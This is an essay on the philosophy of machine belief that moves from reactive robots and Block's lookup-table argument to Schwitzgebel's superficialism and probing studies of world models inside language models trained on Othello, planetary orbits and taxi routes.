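In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, called tortoises, with a minimal electronic "brain" that steered them towards light. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg later described imaginary vehicles, the simplest of which have sensors wired directly to their motors. Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the left of such a vehicle, so that its left light sensor gives a signal of 8 and its right sensor 4. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns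 faster and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle drives towards the lamp, speeding up as it gets closer.

Braitenberg called the first vehicle a coward and the second aggressive. But they differ only in where two wires go, and nothing in either vehicle registers whether the lamp is dangerous. Both act by reflex, though an observer who did not know about the wiring might naturally say that one was afraid.

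In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots from layers of such connections. The layers all worked at the same time, and some could override others. He thought it was better "to use the world as its own model" than to build a model inside the robot. His robots had internal states, but Brooks argued against calling them representations.

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, explains how such a robot could seem to choose between goals. He imagines an insect that feeds on sugar and lives among slow predators. Separate modules make it wander, feed, run away or stop. If something suddenly looms in front of it, the module for stopping overrides the rest. The insect may seem to weigh hunger against safety when it feeds or flees, but its designer wired in the order of priority, and it does not predict what either action would achieve.

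Kirsh accepts that people do some things in a similar way. Someone doing a jigsaw can usually see whether a piece fits, and placing it correctly never makes the rest of the puzzle harder, so there is no need to plan ahead. But he doubts the claim by Brooks and his colleagues that most human activity is like this. A host making tea for guests has to work out how many cups to put on the tray. A child may decide not to hit a dog because it would hurt the dog, although the child cannot see the dog's ability to feel pain. A person who hears that a friend has broken his legs will expect to see crutches and may recognise him from far away by them.

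These examples suggest a test: give a robot information about something its sensors cannot currently detect, and see whether it uses that information later. A robot that responds only to its present surroundings will fail. Brooks's robots could keep some information in their internal states, but Kirsh doubts that such simple states are enough when events could unfold in many ways.

Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe forward models as a step beyond purely reactive robots. A forward model predicts what the sensors will register after a given movement. Even insects appear to have forward models, and some researchers see them as the beginning of cognition, because an agent could use one to simulate an action before performing it. A forward model is much less than a set of beliefs, but it lets a robot detect when an action has not had the expected effect, which Alexander's robot cannot do.

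### A robot that learned to avoid Alvaro

In *An autonomous social robot in fear*, Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs tried to give fear to Maggie, a wheeled robot that interacts with people in a laboratory. Maggie has needs, stored as numbers, that include energy, entertainment and company, and a measure of wellbeing that falls as these needs grow. It learned by trial and error which action most improved its wellbeing in each situation.

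Two people took turns visiting Maggie. Perico always stroked or praised the robot. Alvaro usually did too, but he hit or insulted it in 5 of 37 interactions during training, and each time its need for company rose by ten points. His visits were still good for the robot on average, so ordinary learning would have kept it interacting with him. The engineers therefore had it record the worst outcomes it had experienced with each person as well. Once the record for Alvaro fell below a set limit, a variable called "fear" switched to high whenever he was near.

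The engineers did not program a response to this fear. Maggie learned to go to its charging station if it was near the music player, and to the music player if it was charging. In another version of the experiment, Alvaro chased the robot and left only when he got bored, and the robot learned to stay still. After training, a robot without fear suffered harm in 6 of 23 interactions with Alvaro. The robot with fear avoided him altogether, so it suffered no harm but also missed any good interactions with him.

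The engineers compare this with a fear of flying, which persists although crashes are very rare. The comparison fits because Maggie keeps separate records of average and worst outcomes, and the two conflict. Interacting with Alvaro is good for it on average, but its record of the worst outcomes triggers the retreat. Similarly, a nervous passenger may accept the accident statistics and still be afraid. Unlike a person's phobia, which exposure can reduce, Maggie's fear is permanent. It would return whenever Alvaro came near, even if he had been kind to it for days.

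Maggie is more flexible than the vehicle that turns away from a lamp, because one internal state can produce different responses. But it scores every action in every situation and chooses the one with the highest score, without predicting the future. If someone made the charging station harmful, Maggie would still go there until bad experiences lowered the score. In the final sessions, when the engineers had switched learning off, it would never have stopped going. Its escape therefore resembles a habit more than goal-directed action.

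The robot's variable resembles fear in Adolphs's sense only in outline, because only harmful people trigger it and it is either on or off. The variable's name is not evidence that the robot feels anything.

### A vacuum cleaner at the top of the stairs

A robot vacuum cleaner is a good machine for trying all these tests, because its retreat from a staircase is easily mistaken for caution. Suppose a simple one has a downward light sensor with readings from 0 to 100. The reading is 40 or more over an ordinary floor, 2 over an open staircase and 4 over a black rug. If the reading is below 10, the robot stops, reverses 20 cm, turns and carries on. The reading affects nothing else.

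An observer can begin by varying the stimulus. The robot retreats from the stairs, from the rug and, when dirt covers its sensor, from a pale carpet. The sensor reading is low in all three cases, but only the stairs involve a drop. The robot ignores other evidence of a drop, such as a ball that rolls over the edge and lands with a thud below. If the observer tapes white card just under the sensor, the reading stays high and the robot drives off the top step. Like the candle beside the thermostat, the card shows that the robot responds to its sensor reading and not to its distance from a fall.

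Next she tests whether the robot corrects errors. She stands on the rug, puts a heavy chair on it and lets another vacuum cleaner cross it. The robot still retreats on all fifty trials.

She can also change what happens when the robot retreats. She puts it on a narrow landing with a second drop 15 cm behind its wheels. It detects the first drop, reverses 20 cm and falls down the second. Then she swaps the wires to its motors, so that the command to reverse drives it forwards. When it detects the edge, it now drives over it, much as Hershberger's chicks made their food move away by running towards it.

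Finally, she tries to change the goal. She puts a thick mattress at the bottom of the stairs so that falling no longer does damage, and then makes the floor there very dusty. The robot retreats exactly as before. No part of its program represents the harm of a fall or the value of a clean floor, so she has nothing to change except the rule itself.

This robot has a reflex. Its sensor may represent the floor as missing, but nothing in these results justifies speaking of belief or desire.

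### The same tests on a robot with a map

Suppose a second vacuum cleaner has the same downward sensor, plus a camera and a feeler it can lower in front of its wheels. It keeps a map of the house and estimates the chance of a drop at each place. Before moving, it compares possible routes, counting 5 points for cleaning a patch of floor and minus 100 for a fall.

This robot stays back from the stairs if its sensor, its camera or the rolling ball gives good evidence of a drop. A card under the downward sensor does not fool it, as long as the other evidence is strong enough. If its owner marks a staircase on the map, the robot avoids it without ever having been there. Kirsh thought a purely reactive machine could not use absent information in this way.

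At the black rug, the low reading leads it to estimate a 60% chance of a drop. Crossing would then be worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 100 = −58 points, so it stops. It lowers the feeler, which registers contact 98% of the time on a solid floor and 2% of the time over a drop. The feeler registers contact, and the chance of a drop falls to

(0.6 × 0.02) ÷ (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) = about 3%.

Crossing is now worth about 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 points, so the robot crosses. The same correction should make it allow more time to clean the room, keep enough charge for the extra area, and send another robot across the rug if asked for a safe route. If the only change were that it stopped retreating from the rug, the designer might just have added a rule about rugs.

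On the landing, the robot predicts that reversing will take it over the second drop, so it turns on the spot. If someone swaps its motor wires, it has to notice that it is moving the wrong way and work out which command now takes it backwards. A robot that could not do this might still have beliefs about the stairs, because a person can lose control of her feet and still know where an edge is.

To test the robot's goals, the observer puts 20 points' worth of dust at the bottom of the stairs. With a 100-point penalty for falling, going over the edge would be worth −80 points, so the robot stays at the top. She then reduces the penalty to 5 points. Going over is now worth 15 points, and the robot should do it on its next run, even though it has never been rewarded for falling. If she restores the penalty and builds a ramp elsewhere, it should take the ramp. Putting a mattress at the bottom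 of the stairs is a fairer test than changing the penalty by hand, because the robot then has to work out for itself that a fall would do less harm.

The table shows how far each kind of result would take us.

| Result | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| The robot retreats whenever one sensor gives a low reading, whatever else it has detected | A reflex |
| It keeps a reading steady when someone disturbs it, but has only one way of doing so | A goal in the control engineer's sense |
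| Many unlike clues, including new ones, make it treat a place as a drop | A representation of a drop |
| One piece of evidence corrects that representation and changes several kinds of action at once | A belief that there is, or is not, a drop |
| It finds other means when its usual route fails, and changes course as soon as the outcome loses its value | A desire for that outcome |

The last two results support each other, because a robot that crosses the rug but still stays away from real stairs has not simply stopped trying to avoid falls.

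The tests should also include clues that the designer did not anticipate, like the monkeys' bell. A robot that passed them would still have very few beliefs, all about floors, routes and dust. Searle would deny that it had any, because he thinks running the right program can never be enough for a mind. Even if the robot avoided the stairs by every available means, neither the map nor the points would show that it feared them.

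The designer may have built in the second robot's map, its way of weighing evidence and the penalty for falling. These parts would then be as hard-wired as the first robot's rule, and the second robot also does exactly what its program specifies. So a robot can have a goal even if it only executes its code. Alexander's robot lacks one because its code never compares the results of different actions, and keeps producing the same shot when that shot achieves nothing.

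## A machine that answers from a table: whether behaviour alone can settle belief

An observer who suspects that a robot works from a list of triggers can test it with a clue that its designer forgot. But a machine with a stored response for every possible situation would pass all the behavioural tests described so far, including the monkeys' bell and the mattress at the bottom of the stairs.

Such a machine would also fill a gap in the analogy between the robot and the visitor on the glass walkway. Her trembling misleads someone about what she believes only if they ignore the rest of what she does. To show that a whole pattern of behaviour can suggest beliefs that are not there, we need an agent that lacks the beliefs but always behaves as if it had them.

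### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine of this kind that holds conversations. He was responding to the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block thought judges were too easy to fool, so he considered a stricter standard, under which a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, not being clever.

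Philosophers already had arguments against defining mental states by behaviour. For example, we can easily imagine an actor who shows every sign of pain without feeling any. It is harder to imagine someone perfectly pretending to think, because the pretence itself seems to require thinking. Block wanted an example of a pretender that does not think.

The machine's programmers first write down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. In a smaller version,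 the programmers choose only one reply to each thing the judge might type, and store the conversations as a tree.

Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of that pun and stored it for that point in the conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

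Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on how it is produced, but Block does not require a thinker to work as we do. He thinks that if Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their minds processed information differently. He also thinks a machine's intelligence would be its own, even though people designed it, if they gave it general methods for learning and solving problems. His argument therefore counts only against those hard-wired robots that replay answers somebody else worked out.

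Block extends the argument from conversation to all behaviour. An intelligent creature could have eyes that deliver a grid of black and white dots, like a newspaper photograph. It could then see only a finite number of pictures, and so only a finite number of sequences of pictures in a given time. Programmers could in principle list every sequence and store a suitable movement for each. The resulting robot would act as a person would in every situation, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence.

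### How fast the table grows

Suppose the judge can type any of 1,000 sentences at each turn. The programmers need 1,000 replies for the first turn. The judge can follow each of these with any of 1,000 sentences, so the second turn needs 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million replies, and the third needs a billion. The tenth turn needs

1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ replies.

At a billion replies a second, the programmers would need about 32 trillion years to finish, more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Vision would require an even larger table. A grid ten dots wide and ten dots high can show 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, which is also about 10³⁰. A robot with eyesight this poor would need about as many entries for a single glance as the machine needs for the tenth turn of the conversation.

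Real conversations allow far more than 1,000 sentences. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 sentences. The computer scientist McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows longer messages and arrives at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. By his count, the judge could type about 10³⁶⁷ different messages in a single turn. The observable universe has room for only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubes one Planck length wide, a length far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

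### What an impossible machine can show

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defines intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly, one conceivable exception refutes the definition, even if nobody could build the machine.

McDermott reports that Copeland and Proudfoot answer that Turing never offered a definition of thinking. On their reading, he claimed only that if a machine passes the test in the actual world, it thinks, so an impossible machine is no evidence against his claim.

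In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculates how long a Turing test a machine that answers from a table could pass. The limit is shorter than his earlier estimate, which was based on the age of the universe, because it also accounts for the time the machine needs to fetch a reply from an enormous store. His summary, *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015), puts the limit at a few seconds. Shieber (2006) had already argued that the Turing test can be defended if we accept statistical instead of logical proof and make weak assumptions about which machines could exist.

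Block and Shieber can both be right, because Block asks what intelligence consists of and Shieber asks what counts as evidence for it. Behaviour can be excellent evidence of intelligence without being intelligence itself, just as a high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. Shieber's result helps an observer because no robot can store a response to everything it might meet. If a robot copes with new situations for long enough, it must be working out at least some of its responses.

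She can't tell from the result how the robot works out its answers. Block suggests combining a small tree of replies with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and asking about them. Shieber's limit applies to complete tables, not to mixtures like this.

A defender of the behavioural definition could add that the machine must work without storing a vast number of answers. But Block points out that this requirement is about what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adds it has accepted his conclusion.

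McDermott challenges that conclusion in another way. He agrees that a table written by people would only pass on their thoughts, but argues that nobody has to write it. Suppose a computer program models Aunt Bertha so well that it has whatever beliefs a program can have. Software tools often speed up a program by replacing a repeated instruction with several copies of it. McDermott argues that a long series of such automatic changes, none of which alters the program's replies, could turn the model into a table covering every possible hour of conversation. He asks when the program would stop being intelligent, and finds no plausible answer.

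But a gradual change can still remove something, just as a man can go bald one hair at a time. Another of McDermott's examples suggests what this change might remove. If the judge gives his name as Pradeep and asks for it later, an ordinary program can store the name once and retrieve it. The complete table has separate branches for Pradeep, Fred and Michio, and the replies on each branch already contain the right name. The machine registers the name in a weak sense, because its position in the table depends on the name, but it has no separate record of the name that it could use to compose a new reply.

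### Belief as a pattern on the surface

Block's argument is about intelligence, but philosophers divide in a similar way over belief. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel defends superficialism, the view that what someone believes depends only on fairly obvious facts about them. On the purely behavioural version, these are facts about what they do and would do. On that version, if a solid block of balsa wood always acted exactly as a certain person would, it would share her beliefs, though Schwitzgebel assumes that no such block is physically possible.

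His own version also includes the conscious experiences and further thoughts a person is disposed to have. It leaves out her brain and the details of how she processes information.

Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this tends to say so if asked, feels revolted when she sees a pair, and thinks less of a friend's taste if he wears them. But she may keep quiet if the friend is sensitive and proud of his purchase, or wear a pair herself to put off an unwanted suitor. For Schwitzgebel, believing that they are hideous is just having this pattern of dispositions.

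He compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain explains why she behaves as she does, but being an extravert consists in acting and reacting in certain ways. An alien who acted and reacted in all the same ways would be just as extraverted, whatever was in its head.

Schwitzgebel thinks this view matches our intuitions about unusual cases. Suppose an alien with a completely different internal structure recoils in horror at an advertisement for plaid dungarees and would buy a pair only as a joke. He suggests that most of us would say the alien believes the dungarees are hideous. We would not say this of a creature that was just like us inside but had no tendency to avoid the dungarees or judge people who wore them.

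Schwitzgebel also gives a practical argument. Suppose Trina and Jordan both act, think and feel as though plaid dungarees are hideous, but Jordan's mind has an unusual internal structure. If we said that Trina "believes" they are hideous and Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would need a third word for what the two have in common. That word would be the most useful of the three, because what they have in common is the reason not to buy either of them plaid dungarees. He thinks "belief" already is that word, or should be.

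Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience in his account of belief for the same practical reason. We want to know what a friend privately thinks of a new boyfriend's dungarees, as well as what she will say about them. If she criticised them but secretly felt delighted whenever she saw them, we would hesitate to say she believed they were hideous. Schwitzgebel therefore thinks a being with no experiences could be a borderline believer at best, though he doesn't strongly object to a purely behavioural version of the account.

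On the behavioural version, a robot controlled by Block's table would have beliefs if it had all the right dispositions. Schwitzgebel could deny that the robot fully believes anything if it has no experiences, but he could not give the table itself as a reason.

### The case for an inner cause

Representationalists think a belief is more than a disposition to act. They think it is the inner state that causes the action, just as a cold is the infection that causes the sneezing and coughing.

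Fodor supported this view by noting how well we predict one another. If a friend wants to catch a train and believes it leaves from platform 4, we expect to find her on platform 4. Our success would be surprising if she had no internal states that corresponded to the belief and the desire and caused her to go there. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argued in 2018 that a scientific account of belief has to describe the mental machinery beneath the behaviour.

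The robot vacuum cleaner with a map shows the appeal of explaining behaviour by an inner cause. After its feeler touches the black rug, it crosses the rug, allows more time for cleaning and sends another robot the same way. A superficialist can say that these dispositions changed together, but a representationalist can explain that they did so because all three actions depend on one stored estimate, which the robot changed. If Block's table controlled the robot, the only explanation would be that the programmers had made the table's entries agree.

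Schwitzgebel does not deny that dispositions have inner causes. He objects that studying those causes in people produces a science of human, or perhaps mammalian, belief, and that we should not conclude that robots or aliens lack beliefs merely because they work differently. This is a good reply to anyone who defines belief by the human brain, but it is less effective against a representationalist who requires only that some inner state functions as a belief, since a robot or an alien could have such a state too.

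In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko agrees with the representationalists that people ordinarily think of beliefs as inner causes. When we say a man stayed on the beach because he believed the sea was cold, Posłajko thinks we mean that a stored state made him stay. Schwitzgebel answers that "because" need not refer to such an inner cause, since we also say that a glass broke because it was fragile.

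Posłajko, however, thinks that people are probably wrong about these causes. He accepts that states in the head cause behaviour, but sees no good evidence that any of them match the beliefs we ascribe. People who believe that the sea is cold have little in common, since one stays out of the water while another plunges in to show how tough she is. He answers Fodor's argument with anthropological work suggesting that people in some cultures understand and predict each other well without ascribing inner causes. If so, success in predicting people does not show that beliefs are inner causes.

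This is a reason to be cautious about human beliefs, but it matters less for robots. Nobody has found a belief about the sea in a human brain, whereas an engineer can look up where a robot stores its estimate of a drop and which parts of the program use it.

### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel's own view makes it hard to say whether robots believe anything, because we would have to know whether they are conscious, and he expects experts to disagree about that for a long time. He therefore suggests the term belief*, with an asterisk, for a state that has the behavioural side of belief, with or without conscious experience. He also sets out conditions for belief* in language models.

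Schwitzgebel's main robot example is a nurse's assistant that brings patients their pills. Suppose someone secretly moves the pills while the robot is away. When the next dose is due, the robot goes to the old drawer, and a natural explanation is that it thinks the pills are still there. A sufficiently sophisticated robot would also tell others that the pills were in that drawer. If it found the drawer empty, it would ask whether somebody had moved the pills, then search or call for help instead of offering the patient an empty hand. He would say that this robot had believed* that the pills were in the drawer.

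He expects people to talk this way because it is useful to know whether a robot will go straight to the right drawer or have to search. He also expects them to start leaving off the asterisk. In time, he thinks, "believe" may come to mean what "believe*" means now, and asking whether the robot *really* believes will seem like a philosopher's quibble.

Posłajko is less willing to call such machines believers. He thinks superficialists must be able to say that a system only seems to have beliefs, and since they cannot appeal to its inner workings, they have to judge this by how rich its dispositions are. His example is a robot that answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers, and acts on them to achieve aims others have set, which he calls basically "a mix of a chatbot and a Roomba". He doubts that it has beliefs, because it has no plans or motivations of its own.

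This condition may be too strict, since a severely apathetic patient who makes no plans can still believe it is raining. Posłajko offers it only as a preliminary proposal. He adds that we should ask whether calling robots believers would serve our social and moral aims.

### Do people mean it literally?

People already talk about machines in this way, but they may not mean it literally. In a 1940s experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometrical shapes, and many viewers described the shapes as though they had intentions. Presumably none of them thought that a triangle has a mind. Thellman and colleagues similarly point out that many people might say a robot lawnmower wants to avoid the trees, but would deny that it has a mind or desires.

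People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. The same person may speak spontaneously of what a robot thinks, but deny that it has a mind when asked to think carefully. If she ticks "the robot believes this is an apple" on a questionnaire, she may mean it literally, she may mean only that the robot's object detector has produced the label "apple", or she may be playing along.

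People's actions are no easier to interpret. Weizenbaum's secretary once asked him to leave the room so she could talk to his psychiatrist program in private. Perhaps she thought it understood her, or just didn't want her employer to read what she typed. As Bennett said of animals, a single action fits many combinations of belief and desire.

Thellman and Ziemke know of no evidence that people predict a robot's behaviour better or worse if they think its mental states are real. This supports Schwitzgebel's expectation that people will find the word "believe" useful whatever they think about robot minds. But for the same reason, their using the word does not show that its meaning has changed, or that robots have beliefs.

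### A reflex, a map and a table

Both camps can agree that the simple vacuum cleaner, which reverses whenever its sensor gives a low reading, does not believe there is a drop ahead. A superficialist finds hardly any of the dispositions that go with that belief, because the robot does not warn anyone or take account of other evidence. A representationalist finds a signal that may represent a missing floor, but the robot cannot combine it with other information. Alexander's blue-shooting robot lacks beliefs for much the same reasons. Dennett, who is sometimes willing to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, is an exception among superficialists.

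The disagreement begins with the robot that has a map. It is clearest when we compare that robot with an imagined copy that behaves exactly the same way for an hour but is controlled by a complete table instead of a map.

| Machine | Purely behavioural superficialist | Schwitzgebel | Representationalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner with a retreat reflex | No belief | No belief | No belief |
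| Vacuum cleaner with a map | Belief, if its dispositions are rich enough | Perhaps belief*; a borderline case of belief at best unless it is conscious | Belief, if its stored estimates play the right role |
| Copy controlled by a table | Same as the robot with a map | Same as the robot with a map, if their experiences are the same | No belief |

Representationalists are stricter than superficialists only about the machine that answers from a table, which nobody can build. They can be more lenient about the robot with a map. Many of them do not require a believer to be conscious, so they could say the robot has a belief about the rug, while Schwitzgebel would allow it belief* at most.

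An engineer who can open the machine can test for the kind of state that representationalists have in mind. Suppose the robot with a map has stored a 3% chance of a drop at the rug, and she changes it to 90%. The robot should then stop crossing the rug, plan a shorter cleaning time and stop sending other robots that way. To produce the same changes in the copy, she would have to rewrite every table entry that involves the rug. A representationalist would take this difference as direct evidence that only the first robot has a belief about the rug, while to a purely behavioural superficialist it matters only if it helps to predict what the robot will do.

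## Language models: learned reactions or beliefs about the world

An engineer can change the estimate in a robot's map because somebody designed the map and knows where the robot stores it. Nobody designs the inner states of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers therefore have to find out whether a model has a particular state before they can change it to see what happens.

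### How a language model learns its responses

A language model is a network of simple calculating units whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, which start out random. A training program runs the network on a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. At each point the network predicts the next word or part of a word, and the program adjusts the values slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. Developers then train the network further to respond as a helpful assistant. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compares this assistant to a character in a novel and the model to the novel's author.

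A language model's designers choose the structure of the network and how it learns, but they do not write its responses, so the responses are learned and not hard-wired. This does not show that they come from beliefs, since Pavlov's dogs also learned to salivate at a metronome. A model might pick up a huge collection of verbal habits without representing anything the words are about.

### When a model would have a belief*

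Schwitzgebel proposes five conditions for a language model to have a belief*, the behavioural side of belief. Applied to the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", they are roughly these:

1. When someone asks for the capital of France, the model consistently answers "Paris" or something equivalent.
2. It often mentions that Paris is the capital when this matters to another question, such as why so many embassies are there.
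3. It rarely denies that Paris is the capital, professes ignorance, or denies something that obviously follows, such as that the capital's name begins with P.
4. It combines the sentence with its other beliefs*. If it also believes* that the Seine runs through Paris, it usually answers "the Seine" when someone asks which river runs through the French capital.
5. These tendencies are stable unless the model receives evidence against the sentence. A user's bare insistence on Lyon should not change them, but a credible report that the government has moved there might.

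In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that models did well on common knowledge like this, but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, listed the elements in order, and then concluded that the answer was cobalt. Newer models have replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this example is poor evidence about models today. Schwitzgebel also warns against setting the standard too high, because people are inconsistent too.

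All five conditions concern what the model outputs. A superficialist needs no further evidence, but a machine that looks up its answers in a table could also meet these conditions, so a representationalist will want to examine the model's internal workings.

### Finding a board inside a network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for an inner model in a small network of the same type as a language model. They trained it on the board game Othello, which is simple enough that such a model could be checked. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The network received 20 million games as lists of moves, with no rules or description of the board, and learned to predict a legal next move. Training reduced the share of illegal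 predictions from 93% to 0.01%.

It had not simply memorised the games. When the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, only 0.02% of that copy's predictions on unfamiliar games were illegal moves.

They used probes to look for a board. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict some fact from the numbers a network computes as it runs, which researchers call its activations. These probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, and the best ones were wrong on about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong on about a quarter of squares when applied to an untrained network, so the probes were not working out the board by themselves.

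But a probe can pick up information that the network never uses. The researchers therefore changed the activations until the probe indicated a different board, for instance with one white disc turned black, and let the network continue. If the network used the board to choose moves, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 such tests, its predictions had an average of 0.12 errors when compared with those legal moves, against 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. The method worked just as well on another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and that a table of past games therefore would not cover.

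Li's team had needed fairly complex probes to find the inner board, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that simple probes work if they label pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of model, including larger ones, and reported more direct evidence of an inner board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. That paper also looks for individual units that follow narrow rules. Such rules are compatible with an inner board, just as many different clues could lead a monkey to the single belief that a leopard is near.

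### One law or many rules of thumb

A network that has something like a belief about the board should be able to use it for more than predicting the next move. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving trained networks small new tasks and seeing how they generalised.

In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers gave each board a random label, trained the networks briefly on a few examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to two games that ended in the same position. One network of the type Li's team used scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained copy scored 0.71, so learning Othello had not helped. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. It seemed to have learned just enough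 about the board to predict which moves could come next.

In their other main test, they trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, which depends on the two masses and the distance between them. They used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that the network's answers followed. It found a different wrong law for each of five groups of solar systems, and three of the five left out distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network behaved as if it had many narrow rules of thumb and no general law.

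But a network can represent planetary motion without representing forces. Johannes Kepler accurately described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that how researchers set up a network determines which description it learns, if any. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. The network therefore had to learn from scratch which intervals were close together in space, and it learned this only imprecisely.

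Liu's team gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training. When a network was given the last 100 positions, probes could read off the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it was given only the last two, the result was reversed. The networks given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so the network closest to Newton's account was not the best predictor. These results show that Vafa's result depends partly on the set-up, but since they come from probes alone, they do not show that the networks used what the probes found.

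### A taxi that has a map but sometimes loses its place

A study of simulated taxi rides shows more directly how a network can fail a behavioural test and still represent its world. In 2024 Vafa and other colleagues had trained networks on routes through Manhattan. One, trained on random routes, chose legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes looked nothing like Manhattan, and they concluded that the network was very far from having learned the true map.

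Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same network. They could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections they tested. They then changed the taxi's position in the activations, much as Li's team had changed a disc. In each test the taxi was one move from its destination, and they replaced its position with another intersection one move from the destination in a different direction. The network chose the correct move from the new position in 93% of 200 tests. It never chose that move without the change, and chose it only 8% of the time when they substituted random intersections.

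The network had a map, but it made mistakes on long rides because it represents many intersections in similar ways and sometimes lost track of which one the taxi had reached. Rides in training typically began 9 moves from the destination, compared with 32 in Vafa's test, where 8.5% of rides included an impossible turn. When Beckmann's team strengthened the signal for the taxi's true position after every move, that share fell to 2.7%.

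The similar representations may also help to explain Vafa's Othello result. The network tends to represent two intersections similarly if they allow the same turns, so confusing them often causes no error. Vafa's Othello networks likewise seemed to group boards by their legal moves. A network can therefore group situations by the actions they allow and still tell most of them apart.

But not every network learns a map. The researchers could reliably identify just 12.7% of intersections from the activations of a network trained only on shortest routes. When the test repeatedly forced this network's taxi off course, it never reached the destination, whereas the network trained on wandering taxis did so on 63% of rides. Both networks had learned by predicting the next turn, so we can't tell from how a network learned whether it has a map or rules of thumb.

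### Which inner states would count as beliefs

These networks are small and limited to one subject. To say whether a chatbot believes what it outputs, we need a standard for deciding which of its inner states, if any, are beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that seems to mark sentences as true. Accuracy requires the pattern to be right most of the time on subjects the model has learned about. Coherence requires that if it marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true, it does not also mark the denial as true. Uniformity requires the same pattern to work for chemistry as well as geography. Otherwise the researchers may have found separate markers for capitals and elements rather than a general state of taking something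 to be true. Use requires the model to draw on the pattern when it answers.

The taxi network's record of its position does well on accuracy and use. It is less coherent on long rides, when the activations partly indicate several intersections at once. Uniformity is hard to judge in a network that represents only streets. A representationalist could reasonably say only that the network has something like a belief about where the taxi is.

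Herrmann and Levinstein's inner standards and Schwitzgebel's conditions can lead to different conclusions about a model. If a model stored the right answer but often failed to use it, it would come close to meeting the inner standards but fall short of belief*. The belief of the visitor on the glass walkway shows in most of what she does, but a researcher may need a probe to find what a model has stored.

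### Whether models have desires

If we explain a model's answers by its beliefs, we also have to ask what it wants. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that if a person wrote replies like a chatbot's, we would assume she wanted to be cooperative and believed her words were a cooperative reply. He asks whether the same is true of the model. Bennett's warning applies here, because a single helpful answer could also come from a desire for praise or a habit of continuing text in the usual way.

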